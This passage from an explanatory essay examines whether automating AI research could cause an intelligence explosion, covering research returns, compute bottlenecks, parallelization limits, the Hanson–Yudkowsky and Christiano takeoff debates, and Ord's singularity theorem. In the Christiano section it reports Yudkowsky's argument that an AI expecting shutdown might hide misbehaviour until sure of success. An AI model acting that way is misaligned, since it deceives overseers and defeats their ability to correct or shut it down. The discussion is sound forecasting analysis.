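They also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because they expected to have more compute. An AI trying to improve itself with a fixed number of chips would look for algorithms that made better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. We can't tell from the historical record how many such algorithms exist, because the best-funded laboratories have had little reason to search for them.

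### Who counts as a researcher?

Counting papers or authors in one field misses work done elsewhere. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network, and that idea came in large part from work on computer vision. Adding all the papers on computer vision wouldn't solve the problem, since most have nothing to do with language models.

The OpenAI estimate has a similar gap, because the company also uses ideas from universities and other laboratories. Ho and Whitfill think that research effort at universities has probably grown more slowly than at AI companies, so including it would raise *r*. A modest error in measuring effort is enough to move *r* across 1. If total effort had grown at a rate of 0.9 instead of 1.15, for instance, the estimate would be 1.2 instead of 0.96.

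### What a λ above 1 suggests

The average λ across Ho and Whitfill's three fields is 1.40, which is surprisingly high and another reason for caution. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of earlier R&D studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding more effort at the same time. Ho and Whitfill themselves call a λ above 1 unrealistic. They attribute it to a lack of data and hope that the ratio of λ to β is more accurate than either number alone.

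A single average growth rate gives some information about the ratio but very little about λ or β individually. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues found a 90% range for λ of 0.29 to 6.02.

But the ratio alone doesn't determine how fast an intelligence explosion would be. If *r* is about 1.4 but λ is 0.6, which allows for a good deal of duplicated work, then β is about 0.43, and each doubling of efficiency takes 89% as long as the last, instead of 76%. If the first doubling again takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about three years instead of 17 months. Efficiency would have to rise about a millionfold by then, compared with roughly 500-fold in the original example, and that much improvement may not be possible.

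### What better evidence would look like

Economists designed the standard model for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In AI, both have been growing severalfold a year, and automation could make research effort grow much faster. Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from the existing data and that experiments would now be more useful. For example, a laboratory could randomly assign computing budgets to its research teams and measure how much progress each team made.

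Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the amount of research labour too. This would be expensive with people, so a laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead. An even cheaper method would be to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. The last answer would give an estimate of λ. If managers expected progress to be 1.5 times as fast with twice as much of both, λ would be about 0.6. These answers would be guesses, but the managers would know far more about how the laboratory works than anyone counting papers.

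## Could a bottleneck stop it?

If research needs chips, data or human judgement as well as labour, and extra labour can't replace them, the scarcest input limits the pace. Doubling the number of researchers could then hardly speed up a laboratory, for example because everyone would be waiting for chips. An *r* above 1 would then not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because that threshold assumes that research effort grows in step with research labour.

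### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Imagine a laboratory with 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 experiments a month. Automation raises the number of researchers to 10,000 but adds no chips.

If researchers and experiments are perfect complements, so that every advance takes one of each, the laboratory still makes 100 advances a month and 9,900 researchers have nothing to do. At the other extreme, if a month of one researcher's thought is worth as much as one experiment, the laboratory's output rises from 200 units to 10,100, or about 50-fold.

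Economists describe the cases in between with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [*w* × *C*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − *w*) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

*C* is the compute available for experiments, *L* is research labour, and *w* is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces the other. It is 0 for perfect complements and infinite for perfect substitutes. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the value it approaches, *C*^*w* × *L*^(1−*w*).

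The table shows how much research effort grows if labour increases, compute stays fixed and the two have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 50.5 | 500.5 | No limit |

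If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for an AI that can fully replace human researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed. In the notation of the standard model, progress keeps accelerating only under these conditions:

| σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is greater than β, so *r* is above 1 |
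| Exactly 1 | (1 − *w*) × λ is greater than β |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

If compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, *r* must be above 3 for the loop to keep accelerating. If σ is below 1, no value of λ is high enough, and the loop can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible because a laboratory with a fixed human staff would then also speed up indefinitely.

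A ceiling doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in the sense of years of progress compressed into months. If σ is 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour still makes research effort 17 times as large, whereas if σ is 0.5, no increase in labour can more than double it. So it matters a great deal how far below 1 the true value is.

### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how AI companies had responded to prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. The easier it is to replace people with compute, the bigger this shift will be. A 1% change in relative prices should change the ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent.

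They collected 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. They then modelled experiments in two ways.

In the raw-compute model, the compute input is the amount of compute the researchers have. The estimated σ is 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make labour and compute good substitutes. With equal weights on the two, a hundredfold increase in labour alone would raise research effort about 35-fold.

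In the frontier-experiments model, progress depends on how many experiments the researchers can run at close to the size of the company's largest training runs. As those runs grow, useful experiments have to get larger too. The estimate of σ under this model was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would make labour and experiments perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

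The models disagree because they imply opposite price trends. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs use a thousand times more of it, an experiment the size of the largest run costs a hundred times more. Over the decade, the companies shifted their spending from wages towards compute. According to the raw-compute model, they were buying far more of something that had become cheap, as we would expect if compute could replace labour. According to the frontier-experiments model, they were spending a growing share of their budgets on something that had become expensive, as companies do when they can't manage without it.

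Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. The raw-compute model rests on better data, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the estimate completely, which should not have happened if that model were correct.

The frontier-experiments model has a serious data problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make their estimate badly wrong. Even the 2024 ratio is disputed, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. An error in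 the ratio would not affect σ if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was.

Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis with different data:

| Data | σ, raw-compute model | σ, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

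They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, which is true of the frontier-experiments model but not of the raw-compute model. With different compute prices, the raw-compute estimate falls slightly below 1, where a ceiling applies. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair, but the findings do show that the answer depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

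### Ways around a shortage of compute

Researchers can already predict, to some extent, how well a large model will perform by training a series of much smaller ones and measuring how performance improves with size. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, a laboratory can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment.

In the frontier-experiments model, however, a fixed advantage of this kind does not affect whether progress keeps accelerating. It multiplies the number of useful experiments once, but as the workforce keeps growing, experiments become scarce again relative to it. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn enough from ever smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve extrapolation, but that small experiments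 may reveal little about what works at increasingly large scales. Some algorithms, including the transformer, show most of their benefit only in large models.

Reducing the compute each experiment needs runs into a similar difficulty. If a new algorithm halves the compute for every training run, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality. But it can also train a more capable model on the same chips, and in the frontier-experiments model, useful experiments then need more compute too. The number of useful experiments therefore stays the same unless the algorithm saves proportionally more compute on experiments than on full training runs. A laboratory could instead make its largest runs ten times smaller, which would free enough compute for ten times as many experiments at the new full size. It would give up some capability now for the chance of faster research.

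Better judgement could also save compute. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 ideas a month and one of them works. If its AI researchers think harder about which ideas to test, and ten work, the laboratory makes progress ten times faster with the same chips. The gain can't exceed a hundredfold, because at that point every experiment succeeds, but that would be more than enough for an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems already predict which research ideas will succeed more accurately than human experts do.

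Finally, some ideas need hardly any experiments. Anyone can check with algebra that a faster way to multiply matrices gives the right answer, and a short test shows how much time it saves. A laboratory with millions of AI researchers could look for many such improvements. But nobody can yet prove with algebra that a new network design will learn better, so the researchers might still have to wait for chips to test the most valuable ideas.

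### Training data

Extra researchers and chips might also achieve little if a model has nothing new to learn from. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data accounts for a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He notes that Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs much better. He credits Qwen3's larger and better-targeted training data, which included huge numbers of artificial mathematics and programming problems.

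Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had annual revenue of around $1 billion. Much of the money pays experts to write questions and worked answers, or to build practice versions of websites and other software. He compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, whose makers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. He thinks that covering every human skill this way would be slow and very expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence.

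Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence, and proposes a test. Researchers could train old and new model designs on old and new data with the same amount of compute, and see whether the designs or the data made more difference. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment of this kind. The experiment trained model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public datasets from the same period, and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so a better design helped regardless of which dataset the model was trained on.

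This supports Millidge for small models, but the largest ones may be different. Small models have little capacity, so the quality of their training data matters more. Large models can absorb a lot of mediocre text, and strict filtering may even harm them if it leaves so little data that they have to train on the same text dozens of times. The experiment also doesn't measure how much model designers helped by making large training runs possible, which may have been their main contribution.

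If data drove much of the past progress, the loop could still speed up, provided AI can produce better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* acknowledges that AI researchers could try different ways of filtering text and measure the results. But most of the datasets in the experiment were selections from the same collection of web pages, and filtering a fixed collection can't keep producing better data forever. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 new internet text won't appear fast enough to keep AI improving even at today's pace.

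Models can also learn from their own attempts when a computer can check the answers, which has worked well in mathematics and programming. AI research has a similar advantage, because an AI can change some training code, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, feedback may require slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data therefore seems less likely to stop AI from getting better at AI research than at medicine. Cunningham and colleagues add that most past algorithmic progress may have helped models learn more from each piece of data, which would make a shortage less of a problem.

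### Tasks that AI can't do

Most estimates of *r* treat research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that under this assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

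In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that complement each other, and AI can do only some of them. As AI takes over more tasks, the human researchers concentrate on the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, the most that research effort can grow is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do. Here σ measures how well one research task can make up for another.

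| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum increase if σ is 0 | Maximum increase if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 6-fold |
| 80% | 5-fold | 62-fold |
| 90% | 10-fold | 370-fold |
| 99% | 100-fold | 130,000-fold |

Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61. At that value, a laboratory could increase its research effort almost 370-fold while people still did a tenth of the tasks, as long as it had enough AI labour for the rest. Getting close to that limit would take far more than 370 times its original labour.

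AI progress can raise research effort by making AI capable of more tasks or by making it more efficient, so that each chip does more work. With a fixed number of chips and people, research keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough. Efficiency gains alone don't speed up the tasks that people still have to do, and those tasks then limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI labour over more and more tasks.

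Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both must be above 1. To estimate the return on capability, he uses METR's measurements of how long skilled humans take to do tasks that AI completes in half of its attempts. In the data he used, this length doubled every four to seven months.

| | Central estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

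When he drew values at random from the plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of them. Chan and colleagues estimate that task length has recently been doubling about every three months, which would raise the return on capability but not affect efficiency. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration would continue, more than all the other inputs combined. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

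The 49% isn't an overall probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and for training, either of which could lower it. He also assumes that the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking at a steady rate relative to AI progress. If AI never learned to do the last few per cent of tasks, research effort would eventually stop growing, although the table suggests it might reach a very high level first.

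Nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation longest. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, concludes that AI's effect on any research field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A laboratory that reports only how much of its code AI writes therefore leaves out most of what outsiders need to judge AI's effect on its research.

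### Work that has to wait its turn

Even if AI could do every task, it might not be able to do them all at once. Suppose a project takes 100 days of work, and ten of those days consist of steps that each depend on the result of the last. One researcher finishes in 100 days, ten in 19, and a hundred in just under 11, but even a million would need at least ten days.

The standard model has no such limit. If λ is 0.5, having a hundred times as many researchers always makes progress ten times faster, whether the laboratory starts with ten researchers or ten billion. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. He gives the example of a robot factory. No matter how many of today's engineers joined the team, they couldn't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have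 to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

Trammell proposes that research also needs "parallelization technology", meaning anything that lets people or AIs divide up work, do it at the same time and combine the results. One example would be an accurate simulator of the factory, on which engineers could test many changes at once. Another would be software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Useful research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current technology can put to use.

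What happens after full automation depends on how fast this technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the standard model's prediction still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

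Trammell sees two main obstacles to running AI research in parallel. The first is that training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, each of which needs the result of the one before. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods can shorten each experiment. The second is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results.

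AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and can share code and records immediately. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-off gain but not to remove the limit. He also suspects that AI researchers currently think too much alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because a neural network is easier to alter than a brain.

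Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He believes that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of dividing up their work. That could change quickly if the number of researchers grew a thousandfold, and we couldn't predict the change from past data, because no laboratory has ever had so many. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of a small language model, and measuring how far each team gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination software would show how quickly the coordination limit moves.

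### More chips and a larger economy

A shortage of compute would be less serious if AI helped to produce more of it, either by designing better chips or by earning money to buy more of them. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues explain how these feedback loops could combine with the software feedback loop. They note that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022.

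Suppose labour and compute were perfect complements and labour was plentiful. If a laboratory's compute for experiments doubled every seven months along with the chips, and useful experiments stayed the same size, research effort would also double every seven months. It has already been growing at about that rate, so AI progress would stay near its current pace, without a software intelligence explosion. In the frontier-experiments model, though, the size of useful experiments grows with the largest training runs. If those runs grew as fast as the compute for experiments, the number of useful experiments wouldn't rise, and research effort would stay flat.

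Progress could accelerate through these wider loops only if chips or money also grew faster and faster. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector, including research, would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research would contribute about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in producing final goods, because research on chips has had unusually high returns.

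These low thresholds depend on setting the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 1, so that no human task can become a hard limit. If tasks are stronger complements, extra AI workers add less and less, and growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues show that growth can still become explosive even then if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion about research inside a laboratory. In both analyses, the outcome depends on how quickly AI removes bottlenecks.

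The wider loops are slower than the software loop because they require new factories and data centres, and shortages of electricity or capital could slow them further. Davidson and colleagues add that if the loops are only just strong enough for explosive growth, output might take many decades to grow without limit.

AI companies may get the money for more chips before AI produces the economic benefits that are supposed to fund them. Cunningham and colleagues point out that these companies fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue. Investors who expect AI to become much more valuable can therefore pay for chips in advance. If they lost confidence, the supply of new chips could slow while the technology was still improving.

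### People and institutions

In November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and institutions than on AI's capabilities.

Slow adoption is mostly a bottleneck outside the laboratory. A hospital may need years to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes before it benefits from an AI that diagnoses diseases well. These delays wouldn't stop a laboratory from using the same AI to write training code the day it was ready. AI could therefore improve very quickly at research while most people's working lives changed slowly.

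Their argument would apply to the loop itself if AI stayed much better at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. AI research includes both. A computer can check whether new code runs faster, but deciding which line of research a laboratory should spend a year on is much more open-ended. If the gap persists, such decisions could be among the last tasks people do, and in Tadepalli's model they would limit everything else.

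Organisations also affect the loop through the supply of chips. A company that wants a new data centre may need planning permission, a grid connection and investors who believe that customers will pay. If customers adopt AI slowly, the company's revenue grows slowly too. These delays would do little to stop a laboratory from improving its software, but they could leave it short of the chips it needed to test its ideas.

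## How fast could it run, and where would it stop?

People who expect the loop to accelerate disagree about whether the change would take hours or decades. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had the best-known dispute about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008.

Yudkowsky thought that once researchers could build roughly human-like AI, extra compute and the AI's own contributions would soon make it vastly more intelligent than people. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives his estimate of the time this would take as a few hours to a few years, depending on the starting point. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades or longer.

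### Hanson's toolmakers

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange, which Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company owns a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson pointed out that people have always used tools to improve tools. Occasionally a set of tools improves unusually fast, but these bursts tend to end quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

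The nearest real example of self-improvement Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team should use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools don't seem to have made it radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

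Yudkowsky answered that they would differ in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A mouse, for example, helps an engineer use a computer but doesn't improve the engineer's brain. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the idea, and saw no reason early success would help an AI more than it would help a human team with good tools.

They agreed on much of what would let one competitor get far ahead of the rest. A lead grows if each win brings resources for the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. It shrinks if information leaks and competitors share standards. Hanson thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had not produced a single dominant group, and he expected information to keep leaking.

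### Christiano's mediocre self-improver

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for gradual change, predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output currently takes about 25 years to double, so this "slow" takeoff would still raise annual growth from about 3% to about 19%, and then to 100%.

Christiano's main reason for doubting a fast takeoff was that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and often nearly as useful. He therefore expected someone to build an AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone builds one that is great at it. By the time the great one arrives, the mediocre one will already have sped up research and changed the economy. On this view, self-improvement can lead to runaway growth without a sudden jump. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about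 a one in three chance.

In a published exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have weaker predecessors, but denied that they would have a proportionate effect on the world. He argued by analogy that Fermi's reactor was almost self-sustaining an hour before it passed its threshold, but was no use then to anyone who wanted power. Similarly, the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly 80% as well as the one that worked.

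Yudkowsky gave several reasons why AI might be similar. Regulators could keep useful but imperfect systems off the market, so those systems would barely affect economic growth. An AI that expected to be shut down if anyone caught it misbehaving might do nothing suspicious until it was sure of success. And a laboratory might put a system to work on its own successor, get excited by the result and give the next version ten times as many chips. He stressed that this was one possible course of events and that his whole view did not depend on it.

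Much of the argument concerned chimpanzees, whose brains are similar to ours. Only humans build nuclear plants, so a fairly small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, and could easily have left simple improvements unmade. Developers want useful systems and would look for those improvements early. The Astral Codex Ten article compares evolution to a company that forgets to have a sales department. Its sales leap when it starts one, but few companies make that mistake.

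Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees lack general ability, and that evolution gave humans abilities in many fields at once by changing relatively few genes. He concluded that at least one small design change must have a very broad effect. This is reasonable, but we can't tell from it whether AI developers will come across such a change before less general systems have transformed the economy.

### What has happened since

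So far, AI has developed in roughly the order that Christiano expected. In 2023 the best systems could do AI research tasks that took an expert seconds, and by September 2026 they could do tasks that took hours to days, according to Chan and colleagues. Laboratories therefore had several years of systems that helped with research but couldn't do it alone. Chan and colleagues call progress in those years "rapid but largely steady". The rough estimate by Cunningham and colleagues also suggests that the feedback was real and growing but not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

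Hanson was right that information would leak. By May 2026, models whose weights anyone could download were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to a study that Chan and colleagues cite. He expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. AI has also gone from a curiosity to a research assistant in a few years, which is fast compared with the Industrial Revolution.

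Yudkowsky's prediction was mostly about what happens once AI can take over the research, and no laboratory has reached that point, so the record is weaker evidence against him than it may look. He also expected world output to stay close to its usual trend while AI became very capable, and output is still growing far more slowly than 19% a year. Christiano's four-year doubling could still come first, but powerful AI has so far affected the economy less than people might have expected from his argument.

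### Smooth growth and growth in steps

Yudkowsky once asked how long it would take to develop the next generation of computer chips if the researchers thought a million times faster than people. If human researchers need 18 months, dividing by a million gives 47 seconds, but nobody could build and test the equipment that quickly. The speed of self-improvement depends on how much of each round is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting.

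The standard model treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Ord examines what happens if improvements arrive in steps instead. Audio feedback works this way. If a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the noise grows in a series of jumps. Most people don't notice steps this short, but a round of AI development can last months.

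In the continuous version, ability *A* grows according to

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*p*

After full automation, the standard model has this form with *p* = 1 + λ − β, and *A* reaches infinity in a finite time whenever *p* is above 1. If *p* is 2, *A* starts at 1 and time is in years, this takes exactly one year.

Now suppose the same improvement arrives in yearly steps, so each year adds *A*² to the ability the system had at the start of that year. *A* goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This is far faster than exponential growth, but *A* is still finite after any number of years. The same is true for any formula for the step size, because a finite number of steps, each adding a finite amount, gives a finite total.

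To reach infinity, the steps themselves have to get shorter, which means that the generation time has to fall. Let *Tₙ* be the time that the *n*th trip around the loop takes, and let Δ*Aₙ* be the ability it adds. Ord's singularity theorem states that *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, and

Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … grows without limit

The proof has three cases. If the times add up to infinity, the system completes only finitely many trips before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, *A* never passes some fixed level, even after infinitely many trips. If the times have a finite total but the gains add up to infinity, the system completes every trip by a certain date, and by then *A* has passed every finite level.

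A system can't make up for failing one condition by doing very well on the other. If the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the times add up to infinity, so *A* stays finite however large the gains are. If the *n*th trip instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly less, the times add up to about 101 years, and *A* then reaches infinity even if the trips add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The first million trips would take about 13 years and add only 14 units, so a system can satisfy the theorem and still be unimpressive for a long time.

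The theorem concerns generation time, not the time *A* takes to double. If every trip lasts three months but multiplies *A* by more than the one before, the doubling time shrinks towards zero. *A* still never becomes infinite, because there are only four trips a year.

### Solomonoff's four years

Solomonoff's 1985 model satisfies both conditions. It works like the "speed explosion" Chalmers described, in which AIs speed up the computers they run on and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four years.

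The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the total time can be finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. If the first generation takes a year and the machines in the *n*th generation are *n*² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take about 1.6 years. If the machines are only *n* times as fast, the total is infinite.

But making a new chip takes time, however quickly its designers think. The table shows what happens to Solomonoff's example if no generation can take less than three months. In the last column, each generation after the 45th month also brings a larger gain than the one before: twofold, then threefold, then fourfold, and so on.

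| Months since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum | The same minimum, with growing gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 48 | Infinite | 32 | 32 |
| 51 | | 64 | 96 |
| 54 | | 128 | 384 |
| 60 | | 512 | 11,520 |

A minimum generation time removes the infinity in both cases. If each generation doubles speed, growth is faster than exponential until the generation time reaches its minimum of three months. Growth is then exponential but still extremely fast, at 16-fold a year. Growth would stay faster than exponential only if each generation multiplied speed by more than the previous one did. That could happen if more capable researchers found more improvements in each three-month cycle, even as ideas got harder to find.

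### What a three-month training run allows

The length of today's largest training runs doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, but it means each new model would have to be a much bigger advance than laboratories are used to.

Algorithmic efficiency has recently tripled each year. If progress became ten times as fast, efficiency would rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, in a year. The table shows how much each generation would have to contribute.

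| Generation time | Generations per year | Gain in efficiency needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 243-fold |
| 3 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| 1 month | 12 | 2.5-fold |
| 1 week | 52 | 24% |
| 1 day | 365 | 3% |

If each generation took three months, each new model would need to make two and a half years of progress at the old rate. AI researchers could keep working while the next model trained, but they wouldn't get any better until it was ready.

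If better algorithms doubled training efficiency, a laboratory could train an equally capable model in 45 days instead of 90, or a more capable model in the original 90 days. It could also divide the gain between speed and ability, but it couldn't use all of it for both.

It could also keep improving a model that it has already trained. Chan and colleagues suggest this as a way around long training runs, though they say it is unclear how far this can go. Developers can train a model further on particular tasks, or improve its scaffold, the software that supplies its instructions and tools. According to Ord, each generation could take seconds in a loop that redesigns scaffolds, takes months in one that redesigns the main phase of training, and could take decades in one that replaces the machines used to print chips.

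The fastest loops probably run out of improvements first. Suppose that successive rounds of work on one model's scaffold make the model 20%, then 10%, then 5% more able, with the gain halving each round. The total gain never exceeds about 46%, however quickly the rounds follow one another. Such a loop could meet the condition on time in Ord's theorem, but not the condition on gains. Training new models could bring much larger total gains, but each one takes too long to train. *A* can head towards infinity only if a single process meets both conditions, and none of the loops that laboratories use today looks likely to do so.

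If there is an explosion, Ord expects it to go through several phases. Progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time can't fall further, growth may settle into a new, much faster exponential before it levels off. He suggests that laboratories might have to report their generation times, especially for the two main phases of training.

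It would be hard to tell from progress alone which phase had begun. Suppose some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Economists' usual model would imply that ability would become infinite by some date. But if the monthly growth rate kept rising in the same way, ability would increase about 310-fold in a year and still be finite on every later date. Ord shows more generally that no measurement over a limited period can establish that growth will become infinite, because that depends on what happens afterwards.

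He also warns that a slower explosion could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, society would have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### What would end it

Sooner or later the gains would run out too. Biologists often describe a population that is running out of room with the logistic equation, and Ord applies it to AI:

growth rate of *A* = *g* × (1 − *A*/*K*)

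*K* is the ceiling, and *g* is the growth rate when *A* is far below it. When *A* is 1% of *K*, growth is only 1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, but *A* can double fewer than seven more times. Researchers could therefore see almost perfect exponential growth shortly before it stopped.

Algorithms might set the first limit, because training a model to a given level must take some minimum amount of compute. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency has to rise roughly 500-fold for progress to become ten times faster. If algorithms could improve only 100-fold, progress would reach about six times its original speed and then stall. Ord adds that the best possible neural network might still be far worse than some other kind of program running on the same chips. A system that had perfected neural networks might have to invent a very different kind of program to improve further.

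Better chips could let self-improvement go further. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. An explosion that had used up the gains from software might therefore continue through hardware, though each round of improvement would take longer. Silicon also has limits, and even an ideal silicon chip might do far less computation per unit of energy than physics allows.

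Eventually, the available energy and matter would limit growth. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Ord points out that expansion beyond it would be slow and roughly cubic, since the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled. Doubling the distance would take twice as long and make eight times the volume available, so exponential growth couldn't continue for long.

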